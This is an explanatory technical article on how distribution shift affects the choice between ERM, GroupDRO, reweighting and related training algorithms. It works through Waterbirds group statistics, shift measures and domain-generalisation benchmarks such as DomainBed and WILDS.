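# Choosing a training algorithm under distribution shift: empirical risk minimisation, GroupDRO, undersampling and logit adjustment

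## Why the best training method depends on the shift

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known labels of the training examples as closely as possible. The standard algorithm, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the parameters with the lowest average error over all training examples.

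Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data used to train a model and that of the data it is later tested or used on. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that do not transfer from one hospital to another. It also collects published results for more than thirty algorithms meant to handle such shifts. None of these algorithms performs best in every setting. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) cites several comparisons in which no single method beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) across a range of datasets.

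### What ERM minimises

Take a training set of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is on one example. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, ERM chooses the value of $\theta$ that gives the lowest average loss on the training set,

$$\frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f_\theta(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

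Engineers want to minimise the population risk, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$, which is the expected loss over the distribution $P$ that future cases will come from. They can't compute it because they only have a sample from $P$, so they minimise the average loss over the sample instead. This is sound if the training examples are independent draws from that same $P$.

Empirical risk minimisation weights each of the $n$ training examples by $1/n$, regardless of the test distribution. A type of example that makes up 1% of the training data therefore makes up 1% of the terms in the objective, even if it makes up half of the test data.

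### Waterbirds and accuracy by group

Waterbirds, a small image dataset, illustrates the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (every other species). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest.

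The background is an attribute, a property of an example other than its label. A group is the set of all examples with the same label and attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues give the total of 4,795 training photographs and the size of the smallest group. A later paper that uses the same data, *ExMap* (2024), lists the sizes of all four groups.

| Group | Training photographs | Share |
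|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 photographs (95.0%) correctly but misclassify every photograph in the two small groups.

Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. (Worst-group error is 100% minus this number.) Worst-group accuracy is useful because it does not require guessing the future mix of groups. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy under any mix, because it is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. This guarantee covers only the groups researchers have defined, so it does not extend to, for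 example, waterbirds photographed in a car park.

The average accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues report is an estimate for the skewed training mixture. They split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They then averaged the four groups' test accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the training data.

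### Four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to sort shifts by where they enter a classifier's reasoning. They treat an input $x$ as made of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which bear on the label wherever the example comes from (the shape of the bird), and attributes $a$ (the background). Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

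The left-hand fraction is the evidence from the bird, which is assumed to be stable. The middle fraction is the evidence from the background, and $P(y)$ is how common the class is. Distribution shifts change the background and class terms.

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute $a$ and the label $y$ that holds in the training data but is unreliable later. Formally, $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is much larger than $P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ in training, and the two are equal at test time. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts a well-known medical case in which a skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous.

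In label shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. For example, a model might be trained at a specialist clinic where half the patients have a disease, then used for screening at a general practice where one patient in a hundred has it.

Attribute shift is a change in how common each attribute is. For example, a hospital might train a model on scans mostly from young adults and then use it on a geriatric ward. Yang and colleagues call the imbalance in the training data attribute imbalance, meaning that one attribute is much more common than another within a class. Jiang and Teney use the term covariate shift.

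An unseen domain is a source or setting with no training examples, so $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is zero in training and positive at test time. The usual example is scans from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a learner that receives data from several domains and must do well on one more, which is possible only if something about the task stays constant across all of them. They argue that each algorithm relies on a different assumption about what stays constant.

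Real datasets tend to mix these shifts. Waterbirds has three: 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, 77% of the birds are landbirds, and 74% of the backgrounds are land. The choice of method depends partly on whether there is also an unseen domain, which Waterbirds lacks. Spurious correlations, label shift and attribute shift can all be written as new mixtures of groups already in the training set, so an algorithm can adjust for them by giving the rare groups more weight. This doesn't work for an unseen domain, because the training set has no examples from it to weight.

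### Two models on the same birds

An invented example shows how the shift decides the winner. Suppose two training algorithms produce models A and B with these accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Group | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 93% | +6 |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 91% | −11 |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 89% | −29 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 92% | +3 |

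On the training mixture, A scores about 96.9% and B about 92.7%. On a balanced mixture, with a quarter of the photographs in each group, the same models score 83.5% and 91.3%. The ranking reverses because the groups on which A does much worse than B make up 5% of the training data but half of the balanced data.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so A's lead changes linearly as the mixture moves from the training shares to balanced ones. A leads by 4.28 points at the training mixture and trails by 7.75 at the balanced one, so the two models tie at $4.28/(4.28+7.75)$, or about 36% of the way. At that point the group shares are roughly 56%, 11%, 10% and 23%, in the order of the table, and both models score about 92.2%. A is the better choice if the expected shift towards balance is smaller than that.

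The best method depends on the kind of shift as well as its size. If landbirds and waterbirds become equally common but 95% of each still appear on their usual background, there is label shift but the correlation between class and background is unchanged. A still does better than B in this case, 95.7% to 92.4%. If the classes instead keep their original proportions but each is split evenly between the backgrounds, B does better, 91.7% to 86.7%.

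The numbers for model A are plausible. An ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People often explain the lack of a universal winner by citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. It is a narrower result than its reputation suggests. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out several versions. In a simple one, there are finitely many possible inputs and two labels, and an algorithm $A$ receives the correct labels for a training sample $S$ that leaves some inputs out. Count its errors only on the inputs outside $S$, and average over every possible labelling $f$ of the inputs, all equally likely. Then for every algorithm

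$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim \text{uniform}}\left[L_{\bar{S}}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $L_{\bar{S}}$ is the share of errors outside the sample. No algorithm beats coin-flipping on average.

Their illustration uses bowls of oatmeal, each of which is tasty or not. Three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour, smell) make eight possible bowls, and the learner has tasted six. The two remaining bowls have four possible labellings. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both bowls right under one labelling, one bowl right under two, and neither right under the fourth, so its accuracy averaged over the four labellings is one half. An algorithm that predicted the opposite of every pattern in the data would have the same average accuracy.

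The weakness of the no free lunch argument is that it averages uniformly over all labellings. If every labelling is equally likely, the six bowls carry no information about the other two, and learning is impossible by assumption. Real data are not like this, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show using compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all bit strings of a given length can be shortened by $k$ bits, so fewer than one random string in $10^{29}$ can be shortened by 100 bits. Yet they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tabular and image datasets to well below their raw size. When real problems have regularities like these, algorithms that favour simple patterns can do better across them than other algorithms.

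Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts part of this. He denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution, and says that performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the distribution of problems it will face. But he adds, writing of search algorithms, that knowing the distribution is not uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm. That seems right, and it is the practical difficulty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert needs to justify using the uniform average. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no average, that any algorithm that is a fixed function of the data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

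All of this concerns new inputs without a change of distribution. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart for distribution shift. In its setting, an unknown rule from a known list assigns one of two labels to each of infinitely many inputs. The learner sees the correct labels for a finite set of inputs and must recover the rule for every input. If the list has more than two rules, no finite amount of training data guarantees that the learner can recover the rule for every division of the inputs into seen and unseen.

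If three rules each assign one of two labels to every input, at least two of them must agree on any given input. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Even a million training examples drawn from those inputs cannot distinguish the two rules, so whichever one the learner picks, it fails if the other is true. A guarantee must therefore specify how training and test data differ, as well as what the model can represent. Exact recovery of the true rule is a strict standard, but the same paper notes that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty.

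These proofs show that no method is best under every conceivable shift. One method, or a sensible rule for choosing among several, could still do better over the shifts that occur in practice. Jiang and Teney pursue this possibility. Shifts in real data are not arbitrary, so past results may be informative about new cases.

### When the data fit several answers

Underspecification is a more direct reason for the differences between algorithms. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors may behave very differently on other distributions, and ordinary validation gives no reason to prefer one of them.

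D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average length of infection $D$. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections lasting 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.45 with infections lasting 4 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and 12% with the second. In their simulations, the starting value of $D$ in the fitting routine determined which forecast the model produced.

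Large networks behave similarly. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean images did not usefully predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. Some corruptions had a smaller effect on the spread, and under changes of brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

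Like the random seed, any other part of the training procedure can determine which function a network learns when several fit the training data about equally well. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, treats the optimiser, the routine that updates the parameters, as an implicit prior. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) did the same for the form of the input. They trained a network on values of $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Given the raw number $x$, the network had an error of 0.3% inside that range and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. A network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. However, a certain ninth-degree polynomial differs from the sine by at most about 1% between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. If that polynomial had been the true function, the second network's predictions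 beyond $\pi$ would have been off by almost 100%.

They also proved a limit on how far training data can settle such a question. Suppose two candidate processes differ by $\varepsilon$ (root mean square) on the training range, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ examples. Then no test on those examples can pick the right candidate with probability above $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$ both when the first candidate is true and when the second is, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 examples, the ceiling is 69%. With 10,000 examples it is practically 100%, so the limit matters only when the difference is small relative to the noise and the sample. The limit also applies to cross-validation. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, this result does not assume random labellings. It needs only two smooth, plausible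 candidates, so it can still apply to real data that have structure.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between training and use, and the distinction affects how much a correction reduces accuracy on the training distribution. Ink around a skin lesion can create a structural conflict. It can reflect a doctor's judgement that the rest of the picture lacks, so a model that ignores it must lose some accuracy on the training distribution. Waterbirds is a case of underspecification, because the bird is in plain view. A network can fit the training photographs by recognising birds, or by using the background and memorising the 240 exceptions, so better performance on the rare groups need not reduce accuracy much on the common ones.

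Sagawa and colleagues came close to showing this when they trained one network with ERM and another with group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. With standard settings, both networks classified every training photograph correctly, and average test accuracy was 97.3% for ERM and 97.4% for GroupDRO. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO had extra information because people had specified in advance that the background might change.

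## Measuring what kind of shift a dataset has

An engineer can also use GroupDRO's attribute labels to describe a dataset's likely shifts before training, by counting the examples in each group.

### Three degrees from four counts

For datasets with two classes and two attribute values, Jiang and Teney summarise the counts as three degrees of shift. Let $n_1$ be the number of landbirds on land, $n_2$ waterbirds on land, $n_3$ landbirds on water and $n_4$ waterbirds on water, with $n = 4{,}795$ in total. Then

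$$\begin{aligned} d_{\text{sc}} &= \frac{n_1+n_4}{n} = \frac{4{,}555}{4{,}795} = 0.95 \\ d_{\text{ls}} &= \frac{n_1+n_3}{n} = \frac{3{,}682}{4{,}795} = 0.77 \\ d_{\text{cs}} &= \frac{n_1+n_2}{n} = \frac{3{,}554}{4{,}795} = 0.74 \end{aligned}$$

The spurious-correlation degree $d_{\text{sc}}$ is the share of examples whose label and attribute agree. The label-shift degree $d_{\text{ls}}$ is the share of examples in one class, and the attribute-shift degree $d_{\text{cs}}$ is the share with one attribute value. Jiang and Teney assume a test set with equal groups, so a degree of 0.5 means no shift, and the strength of a shift is the distance from 0.5. For Waterbirds, the strengths are 0.45 for spurious correlation, 0.27 for label shift and 0.24 for attribute shift.

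The three degrees and $n$ carry the same information as the four counts, since $n_1 = n(d_{\text{sc}}+d_{\text{ls}}+d_{\text{cs}}-1)/2$ and the other counts follow by subtraction. Because counts can't be negative, some combinations of degrees are impossible. In particular, $|d_{\text{ls}}-d_{\text{cs}}|$ can't exceed $1-d_{\text{sc}}$. If label and attribute agree in 95% of examples, the class share and the attribute share differ by at most 0.05. In Waterbirds, 77% of the examples are landbirds and 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, which together imply an excess of land backgrounds, so that excess isn't a separate problem.

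When classes and attributes are both unbalanced, an agreement rate $d_{\text{sc}}$ above 0.5 is not by itself evidence of a correlation. If bird and background were independent but kept their present shares, they would still agree in $0.77 \times 0.74 + 0.23 \times 0.26 \approx 0.63$ of the photographs.

### Entropy and mutual information

Yang and colleagues use measures that avoid this problem and work with more than two classes or attribute values. The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$ is largest when all classes are equally common. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of classes gives the normalised entropy, which is 1 for perfect balance and falls towards 0 as one class's share of the examples approaches 100%. The same formula applies to the attribute $A$. In Waterbirds, the normalised entropy is 0.78 for the classes and 0.82 for the backgrounds.

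For the correlation they use normalised mutual information,

$$\text{norm}\,I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}, \qquad I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} P(a,y)\log\frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)P(y)}.$$

Normalised mutual information is 0 when attribute and label are independent, however unbalanced they are, and 1 when each determines the other. In Waterbirds the mutual information is 0.54 bits and the two entropies sum to 1.61 bits, so the normalised value is about 0.67, by far the highest among the datasets for which Yang and colleagues report it. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits and the attribute is gender, it is only 0.11.

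### Why the counts are not enough

A correlation does harm only if the model can exploit it. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) built a dataset with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds, in which the task is to distinguish animals from plants and the attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. Every measure above therefore has the same value for both datasets. But a linear classifier using the features of a pretrained network identified the continent no better than chance, so a network can gain almost nothing from the correlation.

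Bell and colleagues argue that three factors matter: how often label and attribute coincide, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. Counts measure only the first. Yang and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own measures, although they expect networks to infer most of the attributes in their datasets easily.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, whose colours both gave information about the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on the circle's colour more than an optimal classifier would, even if it was the less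 reliable clue.

They found the same tendency in Waterbirds. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved that accuracy.

Their approximate analysis of a wide network with one hidden layer shows how the two properties trade off. Suppose the class means of feature $i$ lie $\mu_i$ standard deviations on either side of the decision boundary, and the feature is multiplied by $a_i$ in the input. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. A feature that predicts the class correctly 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that does so 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. The less reliable feature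 therefore dominates once its scale is about 24% greater. Scale does not create such a preference in a linear network.

### Measuring availability from clusters

Jiang and Teney estimate availability without training a new model. They pass the training examples through the backbone, the pretrained network that turns each input into features, and compute

$$r = \frac{\sum_y l_y}{\sum_a l_a},$$

where $l_y$ is the average distance from an example's features to the centre of its class, and $l_a$ the average distance to the centre of its attribute value. A high $r$ means that examples cluster more tightly by attribute than by label, which suggests that the attribute is easier to learn.

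The correlation itself affects this proxy. Suppose the background moves an example's features 3 units from the overall centre, the bird moves them 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, and unrelated variation moves them 4 units in a third. With four equal groups, the average distances are $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ to the class centre and $\sqrt{4^2+1^2}\approx4.12$ to the background centre, so $r \approx 1.21$. If the classes stay equal but 95% of the birds are on their usual background, the class and background clusters contain nearly the same examples, and $r$ falls to about 1.03 even though the features are the same. For comparing datasets by availability alone, it is better to compute $r$ on equal numbers of examples from each group.

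*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defines availability differently, but its measure rose as the correlation became stronger. On Waterbirds, the measure also ranked the background below the true label, contrary to what Hermann and colleagues inferred from their experiments. The paper lists this ranking as a limitation and relates it to class imbalance, which favours labellings that put most examples in one class.

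### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues instead measure the harm directly by training two models. One, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, uses ERM. The other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, uses reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In Waterbirds a waterbird on land gets 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. They then compare the probabilities that the models assign to the correct labels $Y_{\text{wg}}$ of the worst test group, given its inputs $X_{\text{wg}}$:

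$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A positive $K$ means the reweighted model predicts the worst group better. $K$ is 0.22 for animals and plants and 1.32 for Waterbirds, even though their counts are identical.

Bell and colleagues tested $K$ by altering the data. It rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. It fell when they covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise or replaced them with plain grey, and rose when they added noise to the birds. Mutual information did not reflect the effects of either kind of noise. Using GroupDRO in place of reweighting gave almost the same ranking of datasets (a correlation of 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size also made little difference.

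The table lists $K$ and the count-based measures for five image datasets. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, with race and sex as attributes. MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and NICO++ contains photos of 60 kinds of objects and animals in six contexts, such as grass or rock.

| Dataset | Normalised mutual information | Normalised class entropy | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
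| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.61 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | 0.98 | −0.47 |

CheXpert's attributes are almost independent of the label, yet its $K$ is as high as that of Waterbirds. The likely reason is class imbalance. About 90% of the scans belong to one class, and weighting by group size also raises the weight of the rare class. Yang and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 73.7% by reweighting by class alone, without attribute labels. $K$ is better understood as the benefit of balancing the groups than as a pure measure of spurious correlation. For NICO++ the benefit is negative, meaning the reweighted model predicts the worst group less well than ERM does.

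Computing $K$ requires attribute labels, labelled test examples from the worst group and two trained models. Anyone who has all of these can compare the two models' worst-group accuracy directly. Bell and colleagues intend $K$ mainly for matching a new dataset to a benchmark with a similar value.

### When nobody has labelled the attribute

All these measures need attribute labels, which many datasets lack, and sometimes nobody knows which attribute to suspect. *UNMASK* (2026) addresses this for text classifiers. It first searches for attributes $a$ that change the frequency of a label, so that $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$. It then tests which of these affect a trained model's predictions, because the model may rely on only some of them.

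A common way to infer missing attribute labels is to cluster the examples of each class by their features in a pretrained network and treat each cluster as an attribute value. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for tabular data and passes the estimated groups to GroupDRO. Jiang and Teney tried clustered attributes with their selector, a model that predicts which algorithm suits a dataset. The selector's accuracy changed by −6.5 to +2.8 percentage points across two image collections and two backbones.

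Clustering picks up whatever varies most in the features, which may not be the attribute that will shift. Extra information can help identify that attribute. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes two methods that use it. SSA predicts the attribute from a small number of labelled examples, and GIC learns it from comparison data with a different mix of groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind a model's decisions. It performed poorly with complex features and under severe imbalance, where group labels matter most.

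Small errors in the attribute can badly distort the measurements. Suppose a labelling tool gets 10% of the Waterbirds backgrounds wrong at random. About 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water move into the group of waterbirds on land, while 6 of the 56 real members leave it. The group now has about 156 photographs, two thirds of them wrongly placed. Normalised mutual information drops from 0.67 to 0.37.

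Training seems to tolerate such errors better. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used three image datasets and one text dataset in which an attribute matched the label in 87.5% of training examples and half of test examples. GroupDRO and group-balanced resampling got worse once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they still did better than ERM. But the rarest combinations of label and attribute each made up about 6% of the training data, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds, so it would take more errors for mislabelled examples to outnumber the true members of those groups.

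Grouping by the wrong attribute did more harm than using noisy labels for the right one. Alloula and colleagues modelled their experiments on a chest X-ray classifier that performed unequally for men and women because chest drains and ECG wires appeared in different proportions in the two sexes, not because of anatomy. They therefore split each dataset into two equal halves by a second attribute, with the label matching the spurious attribute in 95% of one half and 80% of the other. ERM models did worse on one half, so an engineer might use the halves as groups. Doing so did worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. The halves were already balanced, and no weighting of them could bring the overall match below 80%. Random groups usually did worse than ERM too. Alloula and colleagues advise against any correction when there is no reason to think the labelled attributes are related to the bias.

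### What the training set cannot show

In the notation of Kim and colleagues, the training distribution is a mixture $\sum_k \pi_k^{\text{tr}} P_k$ of the group distributions $P_k$, and the test distribution is $\sum_k \pi_k^{\text{te}} P_k$. Counting the training examples gives an estimate of $\pi^{\text{tr}}$ but not of $\pi^{\text{te}}$. The 0.77 for Waterbirds indicates a label shift only if both classes will be equally common in use. If 77% of future photographs also show landbirds, there is no label shift, and if 60% do, the shift is smaller than 0.77 suggests. Estimating $\pi^{\text{te}}$ requires knowledge of where the model will be used, or a sample collected there.

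Unseen domains are harder still to detect. Yang and colleagues identify them by checking whether the test set contains groups that are absent from training. For NICO++, they took every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 photographs out of the training data and kept those photographs for validation and testing. A table of training counts shows such a combination as an empty cell, because the same context still appears with other classes. But the normalised entropies are 0.98 for classes and 0.96 for contexts, so by that measure the dataset looks almost perfectly balanced. A hospital that contributed no scans would not appear in the table at all, because nothing in the training data indicates that it exists.

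## Training the standard baseline and what it takes to beat it

Domain generalisation means training a model to work in settings absent from its training data, such as a hospital that contributed no scans. An engineer can train the model with ERM on scans from other hospitals, or use an algorithm designed to find what the scans from different hospitals have in common. Whether a specialised algorithm seems to help depends heavily on how well the ERM baseline was trained.

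### A fair comparison

In domain generalisation, ERM pools the examples from all training domains and ignores where each one came from. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, define its objective for $N$ domains as

$$\min_f \; \frac{L_1(f) + L_2(f) + \dots + L_N(f)}{N},$$

where $L_i(f)$ is the average loss of the model $f$ on the examples from domain $i$. Every domain counts equally here, whatever its size. If one hospital contributes 9,000 scans and another 1,000, each scan from the smaller hospital has nine times the weight of a scan from the larger one. This baseline is therefore already slightly different from ERM in its basic form, which gives every example the same weight.

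ERM and the algorithms compared with it should start from the same backbone, since a better backbone can raise accuracy more than a new algorithm does. They should also use the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping, flipping or altering the colours). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as feature removal. Turning some images grey, for example, makes colour a less reliable clue. If only the new algorithm uses this augmentation, the measured difference between it and ERM will include the augmentation's effect.

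The search budget, the number of settings tried for each algorithm, also affects the comparison. Suppose an algorithm's test accuracy is normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of one point, and the engineer can always recognise the best setting tried. The best of 20 random settings is then on average 1.87 points above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 points above it. An algorithm given 20 settings would therefore beat an identical one given five by about 0.7 points on average. The effect is smaller in practice because validation data are an imperfect guide to the best setting.

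Training with several seeds is more important under distribution shift than on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues found a spread of 2.4 points on pixelated images. With that spread and three seeds per algorithm, the difference between two algorithms' averages has a standard error of $2.4\sqrt{2/3} \approx 2.0$ points. It would take about 46 seeds per algorithm for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. Benchmarks can reduce this noise by averaging over many datasets, but the average may hide a large effect on one of them.

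### DomainBed

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied these rules in DomainBed, a software testbed that changed how researchers judge progress on unseen domains. Until then, papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. The first version of DomainBed compared nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven image datasets. Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST contain altered handwritten digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet have domains that differ in style, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines photographs from different collections, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from cameras in different places.

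For every algorithm and every choice of hidden domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the study three times, with new settings, starting parameters and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They tested three ways of choosing among the settings. The results below are for settings chosen using held-out data from the training domains.

ERM beat the best results in earlier papers, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the main causes were a larger network (ResNet-50, when much of the earlier work used ResNet-18), strong augmentation and careful tuning. They noted that the rival algorithms might also improve with these techniques.

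When all nine algorithms got the same treatment, none beat ERM's average by more than one point. The table shows five of them. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. Mixup trains on blends of examples from two domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. GroupDRO here treats each training domain as a group.

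| Algorithm | Average of seven datasets | DomainNet | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 39.6% | 71.7% |
| ERM | 67.0% | 41.2% | 71.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 33.7% | 70.9% |

If the errors on different datasets are independent, CORAL's lead of 0.2 points is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. GroupDRO's deficit of about 1.4 points is roughly eight standard errors and almost certainly real, but three quarters of it comes from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, GroupDRO trails ERM by only 0.4 points. One possible explanation is that GroupDRO gives much of its weight to DomainNet's hardest training style and that this style doesn't resemble the hidden one. These results also have little bearing on Waterbirds, where the groups are combinations of bird and background that all occur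 in training.

The 2021 version of DomainBed compared fourteen algorithms, up from nine. It again found that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, a conclusion that Zhu and colleagues quote.

### Tests since DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether some of their datasets were realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally collect a few labelled cartoons instead of training only on other styles. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tumour detection in a new hospital and species identification with new camera traps. ERM was much less accurate under these shifts than on data from the training distribution, and existing algorithms did not close the gap.

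WILDS includes only datasets where the shift causes a large drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues left out several where it did not, including one on recognising objects seen from a car in new locations. The benchmark therefore can't show how often real shifts reduce accuracy.

One WILDS task is to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews by reviewers who are not in the training set. Zhu and colleagues reproduce the WILDS leaderboard results, in which ERM had an average accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 71.1% for CORAL, 70.3% for IRM and 70.0% for GroupDRO. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy, ERM reached 54.2%, GroupDRO 53.3% and LISA, the best algorithm on that measure, 54.7%.

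More recent comparisons on the DomainBed datasets have similar results. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) trained ERM and twelve published alternatives with ResNet-50 on four of the datasets. ERM averaged 68.7%, and the alternatives ranged from 63.9% to 69.4%. The paper's two new networks reached 69.5% and 69.2%, but Chen and Seghouane had searched over two architectural settings for them, so leads of 0.8 and 0.5 points are weak evidence that these networks are better than ERM.

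Larger gains appear outside image classification. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. The study ran each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, then reran the best of these with two more seeds, training 7,402 networks in total. The table compares ERM with the best specialised method and with a model trained on data from the test domain, which indicates how much room for improvement there is.

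| Task | ERM | Best rival | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
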